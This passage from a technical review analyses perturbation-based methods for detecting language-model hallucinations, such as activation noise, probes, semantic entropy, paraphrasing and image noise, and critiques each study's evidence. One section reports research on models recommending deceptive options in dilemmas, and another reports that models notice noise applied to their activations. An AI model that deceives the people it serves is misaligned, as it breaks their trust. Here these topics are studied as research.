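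Detecting these errors may not require perturbing the model. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) compared TokUR, a method that perturbs an 8-billion-parameter model and runs it several times, with an estimate from smaller models trained for the purpose. Their AUROCs on GSM8K were nearly the same, at 0.782 and 0.784.

### Honest and deceptive answers

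Noise has a similar effect in a task that doesn't test factual knowledge. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive option in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's work. They then added Gaussian noise to the hidden states while the model reasoned and answered. The noise reversed deceptive recommendations more often than honest ones, as did paraphrasing the dilemma or resampling the reasoning. The researchers conclude that deception occupies smaller and less stable regions of the model's representation space.

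Some of this difference may be arithmetic. When the models answered without reasoning, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are honest and noise leaves that split unchanged. If eight deceptive recommendations become honest, eight honest ones must become deceptive, so the flip rates are 40% for deceptive recommendations and 10% for honest ones. Yuan and colleagues have other evidence for their view, including that models spend longer stretches of their reasoning on the honest side. But the same arithmetic affects any two-option test on which a model is usually right, because its wrong answers will flip at a higher rate simply by being rarer.

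### A probe trained to lose confidence

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, build a theory around the idea that hallucinations are unstable. They borrow from Aleksandr Lyapunov's mathematics of stability, which deals with whether a system stays near its resting state after a small push. They divide a model's representation space into three regions:

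- In the **stable known** region, the model has the relevant facts, and a small disturbance hardly changes its output.
- In the **stable unknown** region, the model lacks the facts and consistently says so or declines to answer.
- In the **unstable boundary** region between them, a small disturbance can change the answer abruptly. Luan and colleagues expect most hallucinations here.

This scheme leaves little room for stable errors. A hidden state $h$ is stable if $\lVert F(h+\delta) - F(h) \rVert < \epsilon$ for every small disturbance $\delta$, where $F$ is the model's computation. A model that gives the same wrong date under every disturbance meets this condition, but its answer doesn't belong in the stable known region, which is for facts, or in the stable unknown region, which is for abstentions. For such cases, *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) proposes measuring gradient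 sensitivity instead, because facts and "stubborn hallucinations" both stay stable under slight noise in the embeddings.

Luan and colleagues' detector is a probe, $V(h, \delta)$. It takes hidden states from three layers, along with a number $\delta$ for the size of the disturbance, and estimates the probability that the model can answer correctly. They trained it with two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0, \frac{\partial V}{\partial \delta}\right)\right]$$

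The first is the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier, applied to undisturbed states. The second penalises the probe whenever its confidence rises as the disturbance grows. If confidence goes from 0.6 to 0.7 while $\delta$ goes from 0.1 to 0.2, the slope and the penalty are both 1. If confidence falls, the penalty is zero. The researchers produced the disturbances by swapping words, inserting random tokens, rearranging sentences and adding Gaussian noise to the hidden states.

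After training, the probe's average confidence fell smoothly as the disturbance grew, from 0.80 to 0.50 on Qwen-3-4B and from 0.69 to 0.48 on Llama-3-8B. The confidence of ordinary probes rose and fell irregularly. Luan and colleagues had trained their probe to produce the smooth decline, so the decline shows that the training worked but is not independent evidence about the language model. They nonetheless take it as confirmation of their theory. The loss also treats right and wrong answers alike, and the published curves average over both. To support the fragility hypothesis, confidence would have to fall faster for wrong answers than for right ones, and the researchers do not compare the two.

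The detection results are better evidence. Luan and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all thresholds. A perfect score is again 1, but guessing scores the share of positive items in the data rather than 0.5, so these figures can't be compared with AUROCs. On TriviaQA, the Lyapunov probe beat a plain probe on all four language models, with gains ranging from 0.023 on Falcon-7B to 0.076 on Llama-3-8B (from 0.788 to 0.865). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the gains were all below 0.01. On PopQA, which asks about entities of varying fame, the Lyapunov probe beat the plain probe by 0.063 on Llama-3-8B but did slightly worse on Qwen-3-4B (0.640 compared with 0.644).

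It isn't clear that these gains come from information about stability. Removing the second loss lowered the TriviaQA scores by 0.030 to 0.053, so that loss helps. Removing the perturbed training data lowered the score by 0.041 for Llama-3-8B but only 0.007 for Llama-2-7B, and raised it slightly for Qwen-3-4B and Falcon-7B. If the probe had learned which answers are unstable under perturbation, its scores should drop when it is trained without perturbed data. The second loss may instead help by reducing overfitting, as many constraints on a classifier do.

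A general sign of instability should also carry over from one dataset to another. Probes trained on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA or CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) still did far better than the model's token probabilities. But they scored 0.05 to 0.21 lower than probes trained on the target dataset, which suggests they learned a good deal that was specific to trivia questions.

### When truthful answers move further

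Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025) expect the opposite pattern in *Shaking to Reveal*. In their method, Sample-Specific Prompting, they give the model a question and its own answer and ask whether the answer is true. They then ask again with a short "noise prompt" inserted after the answer. The model writes the first version of this prompt, following instructions to produce a stylistic sentence that doesn't change the meaning. A small trained network then adjusts the sentence's embeddings (the vectors that represent its tokens) to suit each question.

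The detector compares a hidden state from a middle layer with and without the noise prompt. A trained encoder converts the two states into vectors $z$ and $\tilde z$, and the discrepancy score is

$$\mathrm{Disc}(z, \tilde z) = 1 - \cos(z, \tilde z).$$

Two vectors that point the same way score 0, and perpendicular ones score 1. A high score counts as a sign that the answer is truthful.

The reasoning is that a correct answer depends on evidence that the noise prompt may obscure, while a hallucinated answer has little evidence behind it to obscure. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) uses a related idea without training, detecting hallucinations where a model's hidden states for its output have become decoupled from those for its input. But the reasoning behind the noise prompt applies to perturbations of the evidence, and a stylistic sentence that preserves the meaning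 is an irrelevant perturbation. The argument works only if adjusting the prompt makes it interfere with the model's use of the evidence.

Luo and colleagues trained the encoder and the prompt network on just 100 labelled answers. The loss for each answer is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} \max(0,\ \cos(z, \tilde z) - 0.3) & \text{if it is truthful} \\ \max(0,\ 0.7 - \cos(z, \tilde z)) & \text{if it is hallucinated.} \end{cases}$$

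Suppose the cosine is 0.5 for both a truthful answer and a hallucinated one. Each incurs a loss of 0.2. Training then pushes the truthful answer's cosine down towards 0.3 and the hallucinated answer's up towards 0.7, so the detector learns that truthful answers move further than hallucinated ones.

The resulting detector's AUROC averaged 0.754 over four datasets on Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.717 for the next best method, a linear probe. On Qwen2.5-7B it averaged 0.727, compared with 0.691 for the next best method. On CoQA, however, checking the answer against resampled ones did better on both models. The detector's advantage over a linear probe was also larger when there was less training data. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the detector scored 0.734 and the probe 0.687 with 100 labelled answers, but with 512 they scored 0.772 and 0.767.

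Luo and colleagues do not report how far truthful and hallucinated answers move before any training, so the direction of the effect is an assumption. Their ablations, all on Llama-3-8B, give only hints. Without the encoder, the average AUROC fell from 0.754 to 0.658. This is still above chance, which suggests that the unencoded states of truthful answers do move somewhat further. However, that version apparently kept the trained noise prompts, so it does not show what happens without training. With the encoder but a fixed noise prompt, the average was 0.709.

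The most informative ablation reversed the objective, so that training pushed hallucinated answers to move further. If the hidden states contained only the pattern that Luo and colleagues describe, this detector should have failed, but its average AUROC was 0.676. It did much worse than the original on TruthfulQA (0.580 against 0.734), but only slightly worse on TydiQA-GP, a reading-comprehension set (0.714 against 0.740). The encoder can apparently use other features to distinguish many truthful answers from hallucinated ones, and then produce a large or small displacement as the loss requires.

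How far a hidden state moves can also depend on factors other than the answer's truth. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question to later tokens. This changed the predictions of a truthfulness probe a lot for some answers and barely at all for others. The probe seems to rely on the link between question and answer in some cases and on the answer alone in others. A disturbance could therefore move the hidden states of two equally true answers by very different amounts.

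### Movement measured without a trained detector

In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) measured displacement without training anything on examples of right and wrong answers. They asked 16 models for the same facts and calculations in the original wording, in a paraphrase, in another format, with added context, and in another language. Each time, they recorded the hidden state just before the answer began.

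Most of the movement had nothing to do with the particular fact. Asking in another language, for instance, shifts the hidden states for all facts in much the same way. These shared shifts made up 93% to 96% of the squared movement. Shi and colleagues removed them and divided what was left by the typical distance between two different facts of the same type. If $d$ is the result, the stability score is $1/(1+d)$, so a fact that moved as far as the typical distance to another fact scores 0.5. (The full score also averages over the later layers.)

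They then took the items that a model had answered correctly in the original wording. For Qwen2.5-7B, the more stable items stayed correct 83.8% of the time under a new kind of rewording, compared with 66.3% for the less stable ones. An item's stability score did not include the rewording used to test it, so this is a real prediction. In this study, items with more movement had less reliable answers, contrary to what Luo and colleagues assume.

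The movement also affects the model's answers. Replacing a reworded question's hidden state in the last quarter of the layers with the state from the original wording restored the right answer 87% of the time. Using the state from a different item of the same type restored it 7% of the time.

Even so, the comparison covers only answers that started out correct. It shows that some correct answers have weaker support than others, but not that wrong answers move more than right ones. Some of the figures suggest that a model's states can be quite stable when its answers are wrong. Gemma-3-1B got only 2% of the mathematics questions right, yet its average stability on them was 0.684, higher than that of any of the four Qwen2.5 models, which got between 63% and 76% right. Models differ in many ways, so comparing their averages is weak evidence about individual answers, but it does show that a high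 score can't be taken as a sign of knowledge.

### How the results fit together

| Study | Disturbance | What the researchers measured | Pattern | Did training impose the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Noise in the activations | Variation in the final answer | Wrong answers vary more | No, though they tuned the size of the noise |
| Luan and colleagues | Altered text and noise in hidden states | A probe's confidence | Confidence falls for right and wrong answers together | Yes |
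| Luo and colleagues | A sentence after the answer | Displacement of an encoded hidden state | Truthful answers move further | Yes |
| Shi and colleagues | Rewording of the question | Displacement of a hidden state | Among correct answers, those that move further fail more often | No |

A disturbance can move a model's hidden state without changing its answer. The answer changes only if the state moves far enough, and in the right direction, for another answer to score higher. Suppose a grounded answer scores 5 points above the next-best answer and a disturbance reduces that lead by 2. The answer stays the same. An invented answer with a lead of half a point can change after losing 1 point, although its state may have moved only half as far. So the states behind truthful answers could move further, as Luo and colleagues expect, while the answers still change less often, as Liu and colleagues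 found.

That would reconcile the two studies, but they may conflict very little. The finding that wrong answers vary more under noise did not require a trained detector, and it recurred across several models and datasets, though the gain was usually modest. The claim that truthful answers move further rests on a detector trained to show it, and the closest measurement without such training suggests the opposite. A single experiment could settle the matter by labeling undisturbed answers, adding the same noise to all of them, and recording how far each hidden state moves and whether the answer changes.

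Such an experiment would also have to allow for models noticing the noise. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) found that eight open models could tell, often perfectly, which of two sentences the researchers had disturbed, at noise levels that left the models' answers to simple questions intact. A changed answer might therefore partly be a reaction to noticing the noise, rather than a sign that the original answer lacked support.

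## Resampling, rephrasing and slightly altering the image

Adding noise to a model's activations requires access to its internals, which companies rarely give for commercial models. But anyone who can send prompts can repeat a question, reword it, or slightly alter the accompanying image. All three are irrelevant perturbations, as long as the reworded question means the same and the altered image still shows the same thing.

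### Semantic entropy

The best-known test of this kind is semantic entropy. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024. It works like this:

1. The model answers the question several times with different random seeds. The 2024 experiments used ten answers at a temperature of 1.
2. Another language model groups the answers that entail (logically imply) each other, given the question.
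3. The tester adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups.

If $p(s)$ is the probability of answer $s$, the share of group $C_i$ is

$$P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s)}{\sum_{s} p(s)}.$$

The semantic entropy, SE, is the entropy of these shares. Each $p(s)$ is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so length alone does not lower an answer's score. When a company does not reveal these probabilities, the tester can count the answers in each group instead. The two versions perform about equally well.

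LLaMA 2 Chat 70B gave scattered answers when asked for the function of the protein STARD10. One sample said it regulates the cell's internal skeleton, another that it inhibits an enzyme involved in making egg and sperm cells, and a third that it helps break down fats. (It transports fats.) None of these entails another, so there are three groups. Suppose their probabilities were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing by the total of 0.6 gives shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and

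$$\mathrm{SE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln 3 + \tfrac{1}{6}\ln 6 \approx 1.01.$$

If we counted samples, each group would have a share of one third, and the entropy would be 1.10. On the fado question, all three sampled answers were Portugal. They form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is 0 whatever their probabilities.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five sets of questions. They judged accuracy on a separate answer, sampled at a temperature of 0.1. This avoids the weakness of the noise experiment by Liu and colleagues, who marked the same answers they used to measure entropy. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.687 for a probe, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

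The researchers withheld the passages that normally accompany some of these questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. So the results are about answers from memory, except for a set of arithmetic problems.

The grouping step can create instability or hide it. The model was asked three times when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and answered "in 1998" once and "on 1 October 1998" twice. The year doesn't entail the full date, so the method split these compatible answers into two groups and flagged them as a confabulation. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century". Conversely, Farquhar and colleagues found that the grouping model had merged "brain" and "central nervous system" as answers to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. Only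 "brain" is right, so the merger would make a model that alternated between the two look consistent.

Longer texts need an extra step, because a model rewriting a biography may replace a sentence about the person's family with one about their job, and that change doesn't show whether the original claim was invented. Farquhar and colleagues therefore extracted 150 claims from biographies by GPT-4, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and resampled the answers. Keeping the question fixed avoids the problem that made the rewritten captions in the ProjectAway experiments hard to interpret.

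### Rewording the question

Resampling with a new seed draws another answer from the same probabilities, while rewording the question changes those probabilities because the model processes different tokens and computes different hidden states. Suppose a model almost always answers "Campbell-Bannerman" to "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" but "Asquith" to "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" Resampling either question alone gives an entropy near 0, which hides the model's sensitivity to phrasing. Pooling equal numbers of answers to both questions reveals it by raising the entropy to about 0.69 ($\ln 2$).

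Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested whether rewording a question detects more errors than resampling. They took 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. They fixed the number of answers per question at 6 or 12 and varied only the number of wordings used to get them. They measured how much the answers differed with semantic entropy and with their own score, the total variance of the answers after each is converted to a vector.

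| AUROC for GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA, semantic entropy | TriviaQA, variance | Natural Questions, semantic entropy | Natural Questions, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 answers to 1 wording | 0.756 | 0.790 | 0.602 | 0.668 |
| 1 answer to each of 6 wordings | 0.803 | 0.849 | 0.620 | 0.696 |
| 12 answers to 1 wording | 0.801 | 0.835 | 0.611 | 0.692 |
| 3 answers to each of 4 wordings | 0.831 | 0.874 | 0.624 | 0.711 |
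| 2 answers to each of 6 wordings | 0.820 | 0.864 | 0.633 | 0.720 |

One answer to each of six wordings did at least as well as twelve answers to a single wording. Rewording helped only a little on Natural Questions, where semantic entropy remained a weak detector.

Cox and colleagues describe these as improvements in calibration, but they measured AUROC, which shows only how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Calibration usually means that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

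Raising the temperature also spreads answers out, and it improved the AUROC in their experiments, but it made the answers less accurate. This makes sense, because a higher temperature flattens the probabilities for every question, including those the model would have got right. Rewording the question improved the AUROC without that loss of accuracy. So did adding irrelevant tokens to the question or changing the system message (the general instructions that precede a conversation), though these helped less. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), fewer questions produced a single group of answers as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.2, but the AUROC did not consistently improve.

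The benefit of rewording also depended on the model's training. With 12 answers on TriviaQA, going from one wording to six raised the AUROC of Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.792 to 0.836. For the base version, which lacked the later training that turns a model into an assistant, it rose only from 0.875 to 0.881. Cox and colleagues suggest that this later training overfits the model to particular phrasings.

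To measure this sensitivity, they split the total variance into the average variance among answers to the same wording and the variance between the averages for different wordings:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between wordings}}{\text{total variance}}$$

In the Balfour example, all the variance is between wordings and $\rho$ is close to 1. With two wordings and six answers to each, $\rho$ on Natural Questions was 32% for the chat model and 26% for the base model. According to Cox and colleagues, $\rho$ would be 17% even for a model unaffected by wording, because averages of six answers differ somewhat by chance.

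### Right answers that depend on the wording

A higher AUROC means that wrong answers vary more than right ones, but right answers can vary a lot too. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in several prompt formats, such as with the options reordered. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, GPT-NeoX-20B changed its choice at least once on 52% of the questions, yet it scored about 29% in every format because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

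Models typically scored 25% to 30% on Med-HALT and on TruthfulQA, but they answered only 15% to 20% of the questions correctly every time. Many of their correct answers therefore depended on the format. Ganesh and colleagues argue that such answers deserve as much caution as inconsistent errors, which is reasonable if the concern is grounding. A model that picks the right drug only when it comes first in the list probably has little evidence for that drug. If a fragility detector flags that choice, scoring against an answer key treats the flag as a mistake, even though the warning may be sound.

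The 52% figure counts a question as unstable if any format changes the answer, so trying more formats can only raise it. The probability that two randomly chosen formats agree doesn't rise just because more formats are tried, and Ganesh and colleagues used it, with a threshold of 0.8, to classify individual questions as consistent or not.

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) notes that paraphrases written by a language model sometimes drift in meaning, so part of the measured instability may also come from the paraphrasing. If a paraphrase shortens "Who succeeded Balfour as Prime Minister?" to "Who succeeded Balfour?", a different name may be correct, since Balfour also had a successor as party leader. Having people check the paraphrases would catch this.

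### Adding slight noise to the image

The evidence that should settle a vision-language model's answer is often in the picture. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that resampling can miss uncertainty in these models. In their example, a model given a picture of a bag outputs "pouch" every time. After they add slight noise to the picture, it outputs "pouch", "bag" or "pocket".

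Their method first records the model's answer to the clean picture at a temperature of zero. It then makes ten noisy copies, each with its own random noise, and samples one answer to each at a temperature of 1. The question stays the same throughout. After grouping the answers by meaning, it picks the most typical answer $p_k$ in each group and computes

$$U = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\, w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'}),$$

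where $w_k$ is the group's share of the answers and $d$ is the distance in meaning between two typical answers. Suppose six answers are "pouch", three are "bag" and one is "pocket". If every distance is 1, then $U = 2(0.18 + 0.06 + 0.03) = 0.54$. If "pocket" is only half as far from "pouch", $U$ falls to 0.48. Semantic entropy would give the same value in both cases.

Huy and colleagues measured how much of the improvement came from the noise on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that combine a picture with general knowledge:

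| AUROC on A-OKVQA | Semantic entropy | Semantic entropy with noisy pictures | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.702 | 0.761 | 0.783 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.732 | 0.775 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.798 |

Most of the gain came from the noise. On ViLP, whose pictures contradict what a model would predict, the full method raised Qwen2.5-VL's AUROC from 0.535 to 0.650, but Gemma-3's only from 0.660 to 0.665.

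It is less clear that the noise tests the model's grasp of the relevant evidence. Huy and colleagues located the objects mentioned in the question and answers, then added noise only to those objects or only to the rest of the picture. The AUROC was 0.791 with noise on the objects and 0.752 with noise on the rest, compared with 0.783 for noise everywhere. Without noise, their scoring method reached 0.711 on Qwen2.5-VL, so more than half of the gain from noise appeared even when the relevant objects were untouched. Background noise may reveal that an answer is only slightly ahead of the alternatives, whatever the reason.

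In one case, Huy and colleagues' method gave a correct answer a high uncertainty score. The image was so unclear that they think the model was right largely by chance. The benchmark counts the high score as an error, although it may well have been justified.

### How strong the disturbance should be

Huy and colleagues use one small, fixed amount of noise (a standard deviation of 20 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255). Some earlier methods disturb the image more with each copy. Huy and colleagues object that strong noise changes what the image shows, so a new answer may be an appropriate response to the altered image. They add that scores that weight all copies equally count badly damaged ones as much as nearly intact ones.

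Among noise levels from 20 to 500, 20 worked best and stronger noise did slightly worse. This supports using small disturbances rather than large ones, but 20 was the lowest level tested, so an even lower one might work better.

In *Uncertainty-o*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite approach, disturbing every part of the prompt at once, in steps from mild to strong. Depending on the task, they reword text, blur or rotate images, change the speed of videos, adjust the volume or pitch of audio, and jitter the points of 3D scans. They compute the entropy of the answers' meanings, usually from five answers.

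This method beat semantic entropy on all twelve tests of understanding. The AUROC rose from 0.621 to 0.777 on one set of audio clips, from 0.527 to 0.665 on one set of 3D scans, and from 0.606 to 0.635 on MM-Vet's questions about images. Many scores were still poor. With GPT-4o on MM-Vet, for example, the AUROC rose only from 0.528 to 0.561.

On a set of video questions, the score was 0.516 with neither input disturbed, 0.530 with the text reworded, 0.541 with the video altered, and 0.554 with both changed. Zhang and colleagues also found that mild disturbances of one input should be paired with mild disturbances of the other, as random pairing lowered the score to 0.511. They did not compare growing disturbances with a constant small one, so their results don't answer Huy and colleagues' objection. The two groups agree that disturbances should preserve the meaning of the input. Across 24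 kinds of disturbance to video, audio and 3D scans, those that did so, such as changing a video's speed, generally worked better for detecting errors than those that altered the meaning, such as cropping the frame.

Their disagreement over rewording has more to do with the purpose of the test. Huy and colleagues combined several paraphrases of each question with several noisy copies of each picture and grouped all the answers by meaning. On Qwen2.5-VL, an average of 54% of the answers in a group came from a single paraphrase, while 39% came from a single noisy copy. The gap was smaller on three other models but in the same direction, so most of the variation came from the wording. The paraphrases also disturbed the input more, moving an embedding of the picture and question nearly five times as far as the noise did. Disturbing both inputs may help catch errors of any kind, but leaving the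 question unchanged is a better way to test whether an answer rests on the picture.

### When the answer stays but the hidden state moves

A model's internal state may change even when its answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted, cropped, rescaled and rotated pictures from SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test of visual understanding, and printed text on some of them. In each case they recorded the model's answer and how far its hidden states had moved.

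The main model tested, Qwen3-VL-2B, changed its answer in 6% of trials when the picture was moved sideways by up to 16 pixels, and in 12% when the picture was tilted 30 degrees. At least one of the alterations changed the answer for 38% of the pictures.

Their counts also allow a rough comparison of right and wrong answers. Sideways shifts changed about 4% of the answers that had been correct and 10% of those that had been wrong, while rotation changed about 9% and 17%. This is fairly direct support for the fragility hypothesis, because the researchers graded the answers to the original pictures and then altered all the pictures in the same ways. However, a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is not necessarily ungrounded, since the model may have misread the picture. Some of the questions are also about positions, and rotating the picture can change the correct answer to those.

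The results on POPE's yes-or-no questions are harder to interpret as a sign of missing evidence. When shown a blank picture, the model nearly always said the object was absent. Altering a real picture pushed some false "yes" answers towards "no", but rotation and rescaling also turned correct "yes" answers into "no". Weakening the visual evidence can move both false and correct "yes" answers towards the model's default of "no".

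On Qwen3-VL-2B, shifting the picture moved the hidden states by 4% of the typical distance between the states for two unrelated pictures, and rotating it moved them by 9%. The only disturbance that came close to the full distance was printing "Answer is" and the letter of an option the model had not chosen. This moved the states by 78% of the distance, though the answer changed in only 19% of trials. On Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, the same text moved the states by about 18% and 21% of the distance.

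Even the 78% figure is weak evidence of hidden instability. The printed words are new content, and a model that reads pictures properly should represent them. The figure also comes from hidden states recorded while the model wrote a free-form answer, but the researchers determined its choice by comparing the probabilities of the listed options, so some of the movement may reflect a differently worded answer. Wani and colleagues acknowledge this and base their conclusions mainly on other measurements, in which the printed text still caused the largest movement in Qwen3-VL-2B.

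A change in the answer should count as stronger evidence that content is fragile than movement in the hidden states. Much of the movement Wani and colleagues measured may have no bearing on the answer because, unlike Shi and colleagues, they did not remove shared shifts. But checking only whether the answer changes is too coarse, because an answer can look equally stable whether the model gives it a much higher probability than the alternatives or only a slightly higher one.

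Wani and colleagues' margin, the gap in log-probability between the chosen option and the next best, falls between the two. Comparing how quickly the margins of right and wrong answers shrink would test hidden fragility better than measuring how far the states move.

A more accurate model doesn't necessarily give more stable answers. Gemma-3-12B was more accurate than Gemma-3-4B on SEED-Bench (53% against 47%), but at least one alteration changed its answer on 67% of the pictures, compared with 47% for the smaller model. A given rate of change therefore can't mean the same thing for every model.

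### Answers that vary for other reasons

When a model's answers vary under any of these tests, the question and picture don't determine its answer. The model may have no evidence, or the question may have several right answers, and the tests don't distinguish these cases. For example, if asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War, a model that has learned both could answer "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half. Its semantic entropy would be 0.69, the same as if it were picking at random between two wrong names.

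*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured how much worse detectors do when a question has several right answers. Its researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They tested five models, including GPT-4.1, and scored each detector by how well it ranked answers for rejection, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. All 16 detectors in the study did worse on the questions with several right answers.

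Uncertainty scores for vague questions were too low on average, perhaps because the models settled on one interpretation and stuck to it. Answers to such questions do sometimes vary as the model switches between interpretations. Mixing vague questions with clear ones lowered semantic entropy's score to 0.444. An ambiguous question can therefore make a grounded answer look unstable or an arbitrary one look stable.

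If a blurred picture could show either a bag or a pouch, a model that alternates between the two is reflecting the evidence fairly well. It would be confabulating if it named a brand that nobody could make out. Showing it a sharper picture, or adding the missing detail to a vague question, would help tell these cases apart. If the answers then agree and are right, the model could use the evidence once it had enough. If they still vary, missing knowledge becomes a more likely explanation.

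A detector can also take ambiguity into account directly. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that combining uncertainty scores with information about each question's ambiguity improved error prediction for every model and dataset tested, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on TriviaQA. Some of its methods need training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, and many subjects have no such labels.

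## Errors that stay the same under resampling

Resampling can also fail in the opposite way, when a model repeats a wrong answer. Asked three times what sport Masahito Noto plays, the open language model LLaDA answered "baseball" each time, though Noto is a footballer. This answer gets the same result on a consistency test as "Portugal" does on the fado question.

Whether such errors count against the fragility hypothesis depends on why they are stable. The hypothesis is compatible with stable misconceptions, which are grounded in bad evidence, but if it is right, stable default guesses should be uncommon. Checking answers against a key doesn't distinguish the two, but comparing different models and different stages of training gives some indication of which kind an error is.

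### Sixteen matching answers

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, recorded a model's answer at temperature 0 and then drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error if any differed.

This test is less strict than it sounds, because the temperature is low. Suppose a single token decides the answer, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives one wrong answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. Halving the temperature squares the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, so the model gives the first answer 94% of the time. All 15 samples then agree in about 40% of trials. Some self-consistent errors would therefore vary under a stronger disturbance.

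Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Llama and Qwen2.5 models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so resampling would miss a larger share of their errors. The self-consistent errors may not all be on the same questions, though. Larger models may correctly answer some questions that smaller ones consistently get wrong, while settling on a single wrong answer to others.

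To compare detectors, the researchers built two test sets for each model. Both contained correct answers and the same number of errors, but the errors were all inconsistent in one set and all self-consistent in the other.

| AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B | SciQ, inconsistent | SciQ, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 | 0.923 | 0.522 |
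| Token probabilities | 0.819 | 0.633 | 0.846 | 0.624 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.763 | 0.625 | 0.802 | 0.684 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.927 | 0.792 |
| Probes on this model and a second one | 0.941 | 0.866 | 0.948 | 0.847 |

Semantic entropy fails to detect these errors almost by definition. If 15 samples agree on an error, the entropy in another batch will nearly always be close to zero. Correct answers sometimes vary, so on average they can look more suspicious than these errors. If every error had an entropy of 0 and 10% of the correct answers had a higher one, the detector would tie on 90% of the pairs of an error and a correct answer and rank the rest in the wrong order, for an AUROC of 0.45.

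The probe's decline from 0.925 to 0.792 is more informative, because the probe doesn't use resampling. The decline suggests that self-consistent errors resemble correct answers in the model's hidden states as well as in its output. But 0.792 is well above chance, so the hidden states contain information about these errors that repeated answers don't provide.

### Asking a second model

The last row of the table shows Tan and colleagues' remedy. They give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, and train another probe on the second model's hidden states. If $s_M$ and $s_V$ are the error scores from the two probes, the combined score is

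$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\, s_V,$$

where the researchers choose $\lambda$ on validation data.

Different models seldom make the same self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. If most of these errors came from false claims that are common on the web, the two models should share more of them, since their training data probably overlap heavily. The low figure suggests that many of the errors are specific to one model. However, Llama-3.1-70B is five times the size of Qwen2.5-14B and may simply have learned more of the right answers.

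The choice of second model also affects what the method measures. When Llama-3.1-70B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best $\lambda$ was 0.85. With Qwen2.5-72B as the checker, it was 1, so the first model's hidden states added nothing. The method then amounts to asking a more knowledgeable model whether the answer is right, and no longer tests whether the first model had evidence for it.

A second model can help even when it is smaller than the first. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B detected that model's self-consistent errors on SciQ with an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B did slightly worse, at 0.813, but combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.845. The smaller model probably has less knowledge overall, but it helps because it doesn't make the same errors.

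Separately trained models also suit Liu and colleagues' Bayesian argument better as alternative models than the ones produced by adding noise. A default guess may stay the same throughout the small region that their noise explores but change in a model trained from a different starting point.

### What an average hides

*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) used a looser definition of a repeated error. It asked four models questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA (whose questions usually require combining two facts), drawing three answers to each. It counted a question as an error only if all three answers were wrong. The error was a "ghost" if at least two of the answers agreed and "flickering" if all three differed. When asked where Oscar statuettes come from, one of the models, Dream, answered "Hollywood" once and "Los Angeles" twice. The answer key has Chicago,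 so this error was a ghost.
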